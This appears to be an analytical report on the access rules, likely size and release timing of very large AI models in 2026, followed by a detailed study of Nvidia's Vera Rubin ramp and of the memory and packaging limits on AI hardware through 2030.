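|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Glasswing members | $25 / $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | API customers and, with changing limits, subscribers | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Vetted organisations | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations, then API customers and ChatGPT subscribers | $10 / $50 |
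| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | API customers and subscribers, with limits | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Vetted organisations | $8 / $40 |

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public in June as Claude Fable 5. It said Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

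Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers were to have access at no extra cost only until 22 June, and Anthropic promised to restore this included access "when sufficient capacity allows". The plan then changed several times. Anthropic temporarily suspended both models after the launch, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* links the return of Mythos 5 to the end of US export controls on that model.

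On 20 July, Anthropic made Fable 5 a permanent part of its Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and of premium Team seats. These subscribers could spend up to half their usage limits on it. Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that a bonus period ended the same day, which cut the regular limits by a third. According to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026), Anthropic blamed the staggered rollout on unexpectedly high demand and said it was investing in more capacity.

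OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at the same price as Fable 5. Willison (2026) reported in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. OpenAI emphasised Astra's low cost per task, saying it had trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. But it charges five times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-6 Sol, the next model down.

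OpenAI also limits who can use Astra and how much. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* reports that ChatGPT's free and $8 plans do not include the model. According to Yotta Labs (2026), the $20 plan includes it only in the work and coding tools, and more expensive plans cap messages weekly or monthly. eesel AI and Yotta Labs both sell AI services, so their summaries are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own price list.

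Anthropic still restricted access to its largest models in early December. Fable 5.2 was 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, generated text up to 30% faster. But the rules in Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* were the same as in July. Subscribers to the expensive plans could use Fable for up to half of their weekly limit, Pro subscribers paid by the token, and free users had no access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

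### How large these models are

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a parameter count for these models. *Behold Mythos!* lists parameter count and architecture among the details that Anthropic kept secret for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure of 10 trillion parameters that circulates online is a guess. It is the best size in one commentator's model, given an assumed training budget and sparsity of 8. A sparsity of 4 or 16 would change the total considerably.

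*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to questions about obscure facts. The theory is that better training can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but storing more facts takes more parameters. The paper calibrates the test on models of known size and applies it to 97 closed models. Among mixture-of-experts models, however, total parameters explain only 67% of the variation in scores. The test also measures "effective capacity", which depends on training data as well as size, so it can't confirm a figure like 10 trillion parameters.

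Prices are even weaker evidence of how many active parameters a model has. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters needs about 2.6 trillion operations for each input token. A GB200 running at 40% of its peak 4-bit speed would process a million such tokens in about 11 minutes. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.21 per GPU-hour, this costs about $0.40, compared with Fable 5's original price of $10. The real cost is higher because GPUs sit idle part of the time and some calculations need more than 4 bits. But the gap between cost and price is still so wide that Fable 5 could have far more or far fewer active parameters at the same price.

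It is also unclear which chips serve these models. Anthropic's IPO filing does not say how it divides its work among the chips it uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Fable 5 may run on Blackwell racks, TPU pods, or both.

### Why they arrived in 2026

A lack of racks was probably not the main obstacle to releasing very large models. If it had been, the models should have appeared soon after the racks did, and first at the companies that had the most of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out 13 to 16 months after Nvidia began shipping GB200 racks in volume, and OpenAI's Astra came out 16 to 19 months after. Anthropic released its model first even though it relied heavily on Trainium2 and TPUs, while OpenAI had early access to Blackwell through Microsoft.

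Racks may still have been necessary. A model of 10 trillion parameters would be slow on the eight-GPU servers that most companies had before 2025, and developers may have waited to train one until they were sure of having racks. Designing, training and testing a new model could easily take a year. This version of the argument fits the dates but is hard to test, because companies don't publish when they chose a model's size.

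Training compute explains the timing better, at least for Anthropic. If it was the main constraint, a larger model should appear several months after a much larger cluster. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, more than the 300,000 in the commentator's estimate for a 2026 model. Mythos existed by March 2026, which leaves about five months for training and testing. But neither company has confirmed where or for how long it trained these models, so the match could be a coincidence.

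A shortage of training compute cannot explain the whole gap. By the commentator's figures, developers in early 2025 could already train a model with an ideal size of 7.2 trillion parameters, and it would have fitted in a single GB200 rack. That is not far from 10 trillion. Developers must have had other reasons for not offering such a model widely in the second half of 2025. One may have been that its quality would not justify its price, as happened with GPT-4.5.

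Safety restrictions explain the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. As expected if safety were the reason, Anthropic served a finished model to trusted customers while withholding it from everyone else, then made a general release after it had added new safeguards. The remaining restrictions are especially clear evidence. Serving costs cannot be why only vetted organisations may use Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2 is the same model at the same price.

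Costs may have contributed to the decision to limit access in the spring, however. Anthropic called the model expensive to serve in its leaked draft, and by June it had cut the price by 60%. Limiting access to a few partners also kept demand low while the company improved efficiency and added hardware. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, and its later conduct supports that, but outside evidence can't show whether the company could have served the public in April.

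Pro subscribers have to pay extra for Fable, and the evidence points to the shortage of computing power and the price of the model as the reasons. Anthropic said in its filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware. Its limits on Fable 5 changed with demand, and it explicitly tied subscribers' access to capacity. Safety does not explain the extra charge, since the same safeguards apply on every plan.

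Competition also affected access. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that Anthropic had originally planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because of concern about capacity, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the plan untenable. The Decoder reported that Sol performed similarly to Fable 5 at a third of the cost. Anthropic still lacked enough hardware for everyone in July, but it gave its best-paying subscribers a share because they might otherwise have left.

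The filing also shows that Anthropic's compute shortage was partly a choice. Tom's Hardware calculated that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Serving cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, so Anthropic could afford to serve more users, but doing so would have taken hardware away from developing its next models.

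Anthropic's next large addition of Nvidia hardware will come from SpaceXAI. Anthropic is renting the GPUs under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion and expects to have all of that capacity in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a shortage of computing power is keeping Fable out of the $20 plan, Anthropic should be able to relax its limits in 2027. If it keeps them with much more hardware running, price is the more likely reason.

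## Vera Rubin, 2024 to November 2026

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's first new generation since manufacturers learned to build GB200 racks in volume, so its ramp gives some idea of how much of Blackwell's delay came from an unfamiliar rack and how much comes with any new chip. The main product is again a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72 (also called the VR200 NVL72), which connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, according to Nvidia (2026). Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM, as much as each GPU in a GB300, but uses the new HBM4 type.

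### Which date to count from

Huang first put the name Rubin on a roadmap in June 2024, before Nvidia had sold any Blackwells. In March 2025 he presented the rack's main specifications and promised it for the second half of 2026. At the time, Nvidia called it the NVL144 because it counted each GPU's two dies separately. Nvidia held the full launch in Las Vegas in January 2026, presenting six chips designed to work together.

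Nvidia sent the first samples to customers in late February, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. Revenue shipments of complete racks began in August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that Microsoft was the first company to deploy a commercial system.

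| Starting point | Date | Months to first revenue shipment (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap mention | June 2024 | 26 |
| Main specifications | March 2025 | 17 |
| Launch, with the first claim of "full production" | January 2026 | 7 |
| First samples | Late February 2026 | 5–6 |
| Second claim of "full production" | 16 March 2026 | 5 |
| Third claim of "full production" | 31 May 2026 | 2–3 |

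Whether Rubin took less time to ship than Blackwell depends on the starting date. Rubin first shipped seven months after its launch, compared with nine months for Blackwell. But Blackwell's specifications were first published at its launch, while Rubin's had already been public for ten months. Counting from the first specifications, Rubin took 17 months, almost twice as long as Blackwell.

The time from first samples to first shipment is a better measure than the lag from launch of how quickly Nvidia and its partners turn a working chip into a product. Rubin took five to six months, about the same as Blackwell's five to seven, even though Nvidia had to change Blackwell's mask in that period. Rubin's lag from launch was shorter largely because Nvidia launched it closer to the first samples.

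It is less clear when customers could rent Rubin GPUs. On 26 August, Nvidia (2026) reported racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Revenue shipments had begun only that month, so some of these were probably pre-production systems. Google was also preparing the A5X, a Rubin-based machine for its cloud customers, according to Verdict's *Nvidia Q1 FY27 net income surges 211% to $58.3bn*. A running rack may not be for rent, because a cloud company can keep its first racks for its own models or for one large customer. Autumn 2026, eight to ten months after launch, is a reasonable estimate for the first production use in the cloud, though general availability may have come later.

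### "Full production", four times

Nvidia claimed in January, March, May and August that Vera Rubin was in full production. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* added "again" to its headline in May and noted that Huang had made similar announcements in January and March.

The claims covered different stages of manufacturing. In January, partners were still validating the first chips. In March, Nvidia said that the original six chips and an inference chip called the Groq 3 LPU were in full production. It also said that partners would sell products based on these seven chips from the second half of the year.

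Two days later, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) reported that memory makers would probably begin supplying HBM4 for Rubin in the second quarter. A Rubin GPU cannot be finished without this memory, so "full production" in March can hardly have meant more than dies, the other chips and a limited number of complete GPUs.

In May, Nvidia announced that Taiwan's largest manufacturers were building servers at scale. Only the August claim coincided with deliveries to paying customers. A buyer who took the January claim to mean that racks were about to arrive would have expected them at least seven months too early.

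### The reported delay

On 8 April, TrendForce cut its forecast for Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29% to 22%. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) attributes the cut to shipment delays with several causes:

- Nvidia needed time to validate HBM4. Each stack has twice as many data connections as the previous type, and a faulty stack can ruin a package that also holds two good compute dies, so Nvidia has to be confident in the memory before it packages GPUs in large numbers.
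- The racks use a new network card, the ConnectX-9 or CX9, in place of the CX8. A cloud company cannot build a large training cluster until the card works reliably.
- Rubin draws much more power than Blackwell, and engineers still had to tune its performance under more advanced liquid cooling.

TrendForce still expected high-end shipments to grow by about 26%, compared with 26.8% before. It raised Blackwell's share from 61% to 71%, offsetting smaller shares for Rubin and for Hopper, whose sales depended on American and Chinese policy. On these figures, Nvidia would ship about a quarter fewer Rubin GPUs than TrendForce had expected, and most of the affected customers would get Blackwell GPUs instead.

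Huang denied that Rubin was late, and Nvidia stood by its schedule. In May it told investors that Rubin would launch in the second half of the year, starting in the third quarter. Volumes would rise in the fourth quarter and again in the first half of 2027, according to Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA conferma il debutto di Vera Rubin nel terzo trimestre 2026*. Lee (2026) reported in late June, in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*, that server suppliers backed Nvidia's account, expecting to finish the product transition that quarter and see an upswing from the next.

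Another memory shortage led Nvidia to halve the memory attached to the Vera CPUs in June, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026). This memory is LPDRAM, a low-power type that phones also use, and suppliers had allocated too little of it to Nvidia in their preliminary plans for 2027. With less memory per module, Nvidia could ship more modules. The change did not affect the HBM that holds a model's weights, but it left operators less room to move KV caches out of HBM when a user pauses.

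Shipments began in August, within the window Nvidia had promised since March 2025 and slightly earlier than the autumn date in its May announcement. But "the second half of 2026" was a wide window, and TrendForce was comparing Rubin with its own earlier volume forecast, not with Nvidia's public schedule. Rubin could therefore ship on time and still fall short of that forecast.

TrendForce's lower forecast, that Rubin would make up 22% of units for the whole year, may still have been too high. Rubin had no production revenue before August and brought in a little under 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. Its share of units must have been smaller than that, because a Rubin GPU costs more than a Blackwell. Rubin could reach 22% for the year only with a very large jump in the last two months, unless TrendForce counts GPUs well before Nvidia sells them.

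### The first $20 billion

Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter from late July to 25 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, by then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, called Rubin's ramp the fastest of any product in Nvidia's history. In May she had said the same of Blackwell.

Kress had forecast in August that Rubin would account for about 20% of data-centre revenue, which Tom's Hardware calculated to be $19.9 billion. Rubin's revenue was almost exactly that, but total data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, about $8 billion more than Tom's Hardware had assumed. Nearly all of the extra revenue therefore came from other products, mainly Blackwell. This would make sense if Nvidia had sold every Rubin rack it could make. Kress said in November that demand for Nvidia's products far exceeded supply.

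Rubin's first-quarter revenue was clearly a record in dollars, exceeding the $11.0 billion that Blackwell brought in during its first quarter. But Nvidia was a much smaller company when Blackwell launched, and Blackwell made up 31% of that quarter's $35.6 billion in data-centre revenue, a much larger share than Rubin did in its first quarter.

Rubin may not have set a record in number of GPUs. Tom's Hardware estimated that $19.9 billion would pay for 2,550 to 3,975 racks, at $5 million to $7.8 million each. These racks would hold 183,500 to 286,100 GPUs. Blackwell's first quarter came to between 260,000 and 330,000 GPUs at Epoch AI's prices. The ranges overlap, but most of Rubin's range is below Blackwell's.

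The difference is due to the price of a rack. A GB200 rack cost $2.6 million to $3.5 million, about half as much as a Rubin rack with the same number of GPUs. Customers pay more because each GPU does more work, and parts have also become more expensive. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027.

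*受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026) reports that the Japanese investment bank Nomura expects worldwide AI server revenue to grow by 143% in 2027, to about $886 billion, while the number of servers grows by 54%. That would raise the average revenue per server by 58%, which Nomura attributes partly to a larger share of high-end systems and higher prices for memory, packaging and circuit boards. Estimates of computing capacity based on revenue will therefore be too high unless they use current prices.

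Nvidia's margins suggest that most of the ramp was still to come. Its gross margin slipped from 75.0% to 74.8% in the first Rubin quarter, but Nvidia expected 71% to 72% in the next, as Rubin shipments grew. Kress said this would be the low point, with margins of 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year. Blackwell caused a similar fall, but with a larger drop in its first quarter, of 1.5 percentage points. Rubin's smaller share of sales may be enough to explain the difference.

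### From revenue to gigawatts

If each rack draws 225 kW and networking outside the rack adds 10%, the total is 247.5 kW per rack. A gigawatt of IT power then supports about 4,040 racks, or 290,000 Rubin GPUs, compared with roughly 480,000 GPUs for the GB200.

| | At $7.8 million per rack | At $5 million per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Racks sold in the quarter | 2,550 | 3,975 |
| Rubin GPUs | 183,500 | 286,100 |
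| IT power | 0.63 GW | 0.98 GW |
| Racks for a full gigawatt would cost | $31.5 billion | $20.2 billion |

Nvidia's first quarter of Rubin sales therefore amounted to between 0.6 and 1.0 GW. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the price. The estimate also depends on rack power, and would be 0.5 to 0.8 GW if each rack drew 190 kW.

The calculation assumes that all of the revenue came from complete racks, which is not quite true. Nvidia also sells Rubin GPUs in smaller servers, and Tom's Hardware expected these to raise the number of GPUs above its estimate. But Nvidia can also sell the Rubin platform's network switches, storage systems and CPUs separately, and if it counted those products in the $20 billion, it sold fewer GPUs. Nvidia has not published a breakdown, so the calculation could be too high or too low.

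Nvidia also records revenue before its hardware is running, especially because it sells much of that hardware to server makers, who may still have to assemble and test the racks.

### What carried over from Blackwell

Rubin reused much of the basic rack design of the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia calls the Rubin rack the third generation of MGX, its standard design for racks and the trays that slide into them. Nvidia said suppliers were working on it in more than 350 factories across 30 countries. Manufacturers and cloud companies had already solved many of the GB200's assembly, testing and software problems.

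Nvidia also changed the parts that were hard to assemble. Kress said in February that the new trays were modular and had no internal cables, which should make them more reliable and easier to repair than Blackwell's. At the time, Tom's Hardware reported a rumour that Nvidia would deliver the compute trays fully assembled, with the chips and cooling installed. That would give server makers less to design and fewer chances to introduce faults, but also fewer ways to distinguish their products.

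Vera Rubin gained less from reuse than the GB300, which could go into halls prepared for the GB200. At 225 kW, a Rubin rack needs about 70% more power than a GB200 rack, so an operator with a fixed supply of electricity can fit only about 60% as many racks in a hall and must check that the wiring and cooling can handle each one. Almost every major chip in the rack was also new, so partners had to validate the GPU, CPU, switch and network card together.

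The clearest sign of a benefit is how quickly customers began using the racks. Shilov reported that, according to Nvidia, large cloud companies had brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. This is plausible because the first Grace Blackwell customers had trouble with their racks.

The claim is hard to compare with other installation times. Nvidia has an interest in making its racks look easy to install, and the month may refer to a customer's first few systems. Epoch AI's three-month estimate for Abilene's first building covered 50,000 GPUs, so a single rack could have taken far less time. The large cloud companies are also the best prepared customers, and a smaller company without a finished, liquid-cooled hall would need longer.

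If every customer took a month to get its racks running after delivery, the Rubin racks in operation when the quarter closed on 25 October would be those delivered by 25 September. Those would be about 65% of the quarter's total if Nvidia delivered at a steady rate from the start of August, or about 40% if weekly deliveries rose steadily from zero. Roughly 0.3 to 0.6 GW of the 0.6 to 1.0 GW sold would then have been running at the close of the quarter, and all of it could have been running by late November.

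### Nomura's lower forecast

Nvidia announced its record quarter on 17 November. Less than two weeks later, news outlets reported that Nomura now expected some Rubin deliveries in early 2027 instead of late 2026. The bank cut its 2026 estimate for Rubin and Rubin Ultra, the larger version due in 2027, from 2.02 million units to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026).

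| Nomura's forecast | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and Rubin Ultra units, 2026 | 2.02 million | 1.63 million | −19% |
| Nvidia NVL72 racks, 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 | −3% |
| Nvidia NVL72 racks, 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 | +14% |
| Nvidia NVL72 racks, both years | 128,000 | 135,000 | +5% |

Even the lower forecast of 1.63 million is much higher than sales so far. If the revenue came from racks, Nvidia had sold fewer than 300,000 Rubin GPUs by 25 October, so it would have to sell more than 1.3 million in the last two months of the year to reach the forecast. At $5 million per rack, these would cost about $93 billion. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the 14 weeks to the end of January. At a steady rate, about $90 billion of that would fall in 2026, so Rubin sales alone would have to slightly exceed Nvidia's total revenue for the period, which also includes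 Blackwell sales.

Nomura is therefore probably counting something other than GPUs in racks that Nvidia has sold. 杨 describes the figure as a forecast of chip supply, which could mean GPUs as they leave the packaging line, weeks or months before Nvidia sells them in finished systems. Nomura could also be counting dies, in which case 1.63 million would be 815,000 GPUs. Either way, the forecast does not mean that 1.63 million Rubin GPUs will be in operation by the end of 2026.

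The 60,000 racks in Nomura's forecast would hold 4.3 million GPUs, far more than its total for Rubin, so most of those GPUs must be Blackwells. Nomura cut its Rubin estimate by 390,000 units, which would fill 5,400 racks if each unit is a whole GPU, but it cut its rack forecast by only 2,000. Blackwell seems to make up for much of the shortfall, as in TrendForce's April forecast.

Nomura's explanation is also close to TrendForce's. It cites poor HBM4 yields, a shortage of TSMC's packaging capacity and the greater cooling needs of dense Rubin systems. The problem with HBM4 in April had been validation, but by November memory makers were supplying it and could not make enough good stacks. EconoTimes does not list the network card, which TrendForce had also mentioned, among the causes.

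杨 interprets the cut as a postponement rather than a sign that the platform has failed, noting that Nvidia had already shipped racks and partners were running them. The higher 2027 forecast supports this reading, but part of the increase comes from new demand, so the forecast does not show that Nvidia will deliver every postponed rack promptly. Nomura raised its 2027 figure because SpaceX plans to expand its computing capacity from about 3 GW at the end of 2026 to more than 13 GW a year later. Nomura expects SpaceX and smaller cloud companies to buy 55% to 60% of Nvidia's racks in 2027. Those purchases depend on finance, construction and power as well as chips.

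Nvidia's results and Nomura's cut are compatible because Nvidia reported what it had sold in the first quarter of the ramp, while Nomura estimated how much more Nvidia's suppliers could produce by the end of the year. In May, Nvidia itself had told investors to expect larger volumes in the first half of 2027 than in 2026.

### Rubin's lags so far

Rubin had reached some of the thresholds by the end of November. Nvidia had probably delivered enough racks for at least one developer to serve its largest model on them. If ten customers had shared the first quarter's deliveries equally, each would have received about 250 to 400 racks, and a model of 10 trillion parameters fits in a single rack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all planned to use Rubin.

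If racks sold at the lower price, Nvidia had delivered a gigawatt within days of the quarter's end. At the higher price, it still had about $12 billion of racks to deliver. That would take seven weeks at the first quarter's average rate, or less if deliveries kept growing. That puts delivery of the first gigawatt between late October and mid-December 2026, 10 to 11 months after launch. Even if installation took only a month, a gigawatt of Rubin would not have been running before late November.

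Rubin had probably not yet passed the threshold of half the new computing capacity Nvidia sold. According to the March 2025 specifications, a Rubin rack has about 3.3 times the 8-bit computing power of a GB300 rack. If a GB300 rack costs around $3.5 million, Rubin offers 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar. On that estimate, Rubin's share of revenue in the October quarter, just under 19%, represents 25% to 35% of the new capacity Nvidia sold. Rubin would need 30% to 40% of data-centre revenue to pass half.

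That could happen in the quarter to January 2027. Nvidia expected total revenue to grow by about $14 billion in that quarter, partly because of Rubin. If Rubin accounted for all the growth, its revenue would reach about $34 billion, or 28% of data-centre revenue. Rubin would then have to replace only a modest amount of Blackwell sales to cross the threshold, if HBM4 supply allows.

| Threshold | Vera Rubin | Months from launch | Blackwell, months from launch | Basis for Rubin |
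|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revenue shipment | August 2026 | 7 | 9 | Tom's Hardware |
| One developer has enough for its largest model | Probably by November 2026 | 10 at most | 14–15 at most | Rough estimate from revenue, for the hardware only |
| 1 GW delivered, all sites | Late October to mid-December 2026 | 10–11 | 11–12 | Rough estimate from revenue |
| Most new Nvidia capacity sold | Quarter to January 2027 at the earliest | 10–13 or more | 8–13 | Projection from Nvidia's forecast and specifications |
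| Most of Nvidia's installed stock | Not yet | – | 16–18 | – |

Rubin reached its first shipment about two months faster than Blackwell, but its first gigawatt only about one month faster. It needed far fewer GPUs to reach a gigawatt because each one draws more power. Manufacturers already knew how to build the rack, but they still had to wait for enough functional memory and chip packages to fill it.

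## Hardware planned for 2027 to 2030 and the supply behind it

Nvidia plans to follow Rubin with an enlarged version, Rubin Ultra, and then a new architecture, Feynman. In March 2025, when it presented Rubin's main specifications, it promised Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and Feynman for 2028. Analysts have since reported large changes to Rubin Ultra and its rack. Memory and packaging, which held back Rubin's ramp, will probably also limit how many of these later chips Nvidia can sell.

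### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

The GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks share a basic 72-GPU design called Oberon. Nvidia designed a new rack, Kyber, for Rubin Ultra. It holds 144 GPUs, and when Nvidia first presented it, each GPU had four compute dies instead of Rubin's two. Nvidia expected a full rack to draw about 600 kW, more than two and a half times as much as a Vera Rubin rack.

Nvidia first called the Kyber system NVL576, after its number of dies, and later NVL144, after its number of GPUs. "NVL576" now refers to a different plan to join eight Oberon racks with optical links into one scale-up system.

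Kyber replaces the copper cables of an Oberon rack with a midplane, a large circuit board that the trays plug into. This saves a lot of cabling work, but the whole rack depends on one very complicated board. In early July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that manufacturers were having trouble making the midplane and that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. Huang had shown the rack on stage only three months earlier (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026).

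SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had dropped its fallback, the NVL72x2, which would have put two Oberon racks back to back. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*, cloud companies disliked its unusual shape and the extra work of running it. Nvidia had reportedly also cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra, leaving a two-die version with about half the performance. Optical links between the rack switches would not arrive until Feynman. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) concluded that Nvidia had no proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra GPUs than an Oberon rack holds.

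Nvidia responded, "Our roadmap is intact." Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, took this as a denial of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* reads it more carefully, noting that Nvidia still intends to offer the products on its roadmap but did not say whether they would arrive on the original dates. Huang flatly denied a delay that month, but he was talking about Vera Rubin. According to Shilov, Kress said in November that the roadmap was on track, which is ambiguous in the same way.

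| Plan | Date first given | Latest date | Basis for the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | 2027–2028 | Nvidia's agreement with Amazon |
| Four-die version of Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Cancelled | Reported, not confirmed |
| Kyber NVL144 rack | Second half of 2027 | 2028 | Reported by SemiAnalysis, not confirmed |
| NVL72x2 | No public date | Cancelled | Reported by SemiAnalysis, not confirmed |
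| NVL576 (eight linked racks) | Rubin generation | Late, or in small numbers | Reported by SemiAnalysis, not confirmed |
| Feynman | 2028 | 2028 | Nvidia's roadmap |

Most of the press coverage repeats SemiAnalysis' claims, so it adds little evidence. The four-die cancellation may have a second source, since Tom's Hardware attributes it to a separate, earlier report. Rubin Ultra itself is still in Nvidia's plans. In late August, Amazon agreed to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs, including Rubin Ultra, in 2027 and 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Beats Expectations On All Q2 Metrics*.

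If the reports are right, Nvidia's largest scale-up system will have 72 GPUs until sometime in 2028. AMD expects to connect up to 256 of its MI500-series accelerators, and Google already has much larger pods. Nvidia could still sell as many chips, because it can put Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks. Cancelling the four-die GPU may not reduce total computing capacity much, because each one would use about as much silicon as two ordinary GPUs.

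Keeping the old rack could speed up Rubin Ultra's ramp, as it did for the GB300. Kyber will probably ramp more slowly, like the GB200, because few existing data halls can power and cool a 600 kW rack.

### Packaging, memory and logic

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic capacity, which is used to make the compute dies. As in 2023, they could still take logic capacity from phone and laptop chips, but there was very little packaging or HBM left to take.

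Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario about very rapid AI progress, is the most detailed public forecast of these limits. Dean estimated that packaging and HBM capacity had both grown about 2.5 times in 2024. He expected raw capacity to double each year from then on, but divided that growth factor by 1.2 because the products were becoming harder to make. HBM stacks, for example, are growing from eight layers of memory chips to 12 and then 16. He therefore forecast that the total area of AI chips would grow about 1.65 times a year.

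| Input | Growth around 2024 | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 2.5 times in 2024, with TSMC planning 1.6 times a year through 2026 | About 1.5 years, by TSMC's estimate in 2023 |
| HBM | 2.5 times in 2024, with SK Hynix projecting 1.6 times a year for demand | About 2 years in an existing factory, longer in a new one |
| Leading-edge logic | About 15% a year | About 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 to build one |

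The two-year figure for HBM is Epoch AI's estimate for upgrading a logic factory, applied here to memory. New equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the manufacturer then has to install it and raise yields. Memory makers have to take the same steps, although they can get some HBM sooner by converting lines that now make ordinary memory.

Logic supply was the least of these problems in 2025, but that may change. If the total area of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.65 each year and advanced logic capacity grows by 15%, AI chips' share of that capacity would rise from 12% in 2025 to 25% in 2027. Chip designers are also moving to the same manufacturing process. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, but Rubin uses 3 nm, as do Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350 series. Many of the newest phone and laptop chips also need 3 nm capacity.

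Spare 5 nm capacity cannot make 3 nm dies unless TSMC converts the lines. If 3 nm lines were a third of advanced logic capacity and all AI chips moved to them, AI chips' 12% share of advanced logic capacity would become 36% of 3 nm capacity, before any growth in the number of chips. Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before the end of 2027, but his calculation combined the 5 nm and 3 nm lines, so a shortage at 3 nm alone could come sooner.

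Memory seems to be the tightest limit for now. Kress expects Nvidia's supply to fall short of demand until at least the end of its fiscal year 2028, in January 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. CIO Dive reports that she attributed the tight memory supply to the same surge in demand that is driving Nvidia's growth, and said Nvidia was working with all three major suppliers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, to increase capacity. All three are already running at full capacity. Industry estimates from Bloomberg, cited by Asianet Newsable, suggest that memory will remain short for years.

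Nvidia is also paying to expand packaging. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more in investment at Amkor's competitor SPIL. Kinsus, which makes package substrates, plans to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. These projects should ease packaging and substrate constraints, but they do not increase the supply of HBM.

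### Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments, which are promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity, rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 (Nvidia, *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary*) to $95.2 billion three months later (Nvidia, *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*). They reached $279 billion by July 2026 and $390 billion by October. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory purchases covering several years.

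The July figures below come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the October figures come from Shilov. The last October figure is what remains of the total. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from early 2027 to January 2028.

| Fiscal year | Commitments at 26 July 2026 | Commitments at 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
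| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | About $26 billion |
| **Total** | **$279 billion** | **$390 billion** |

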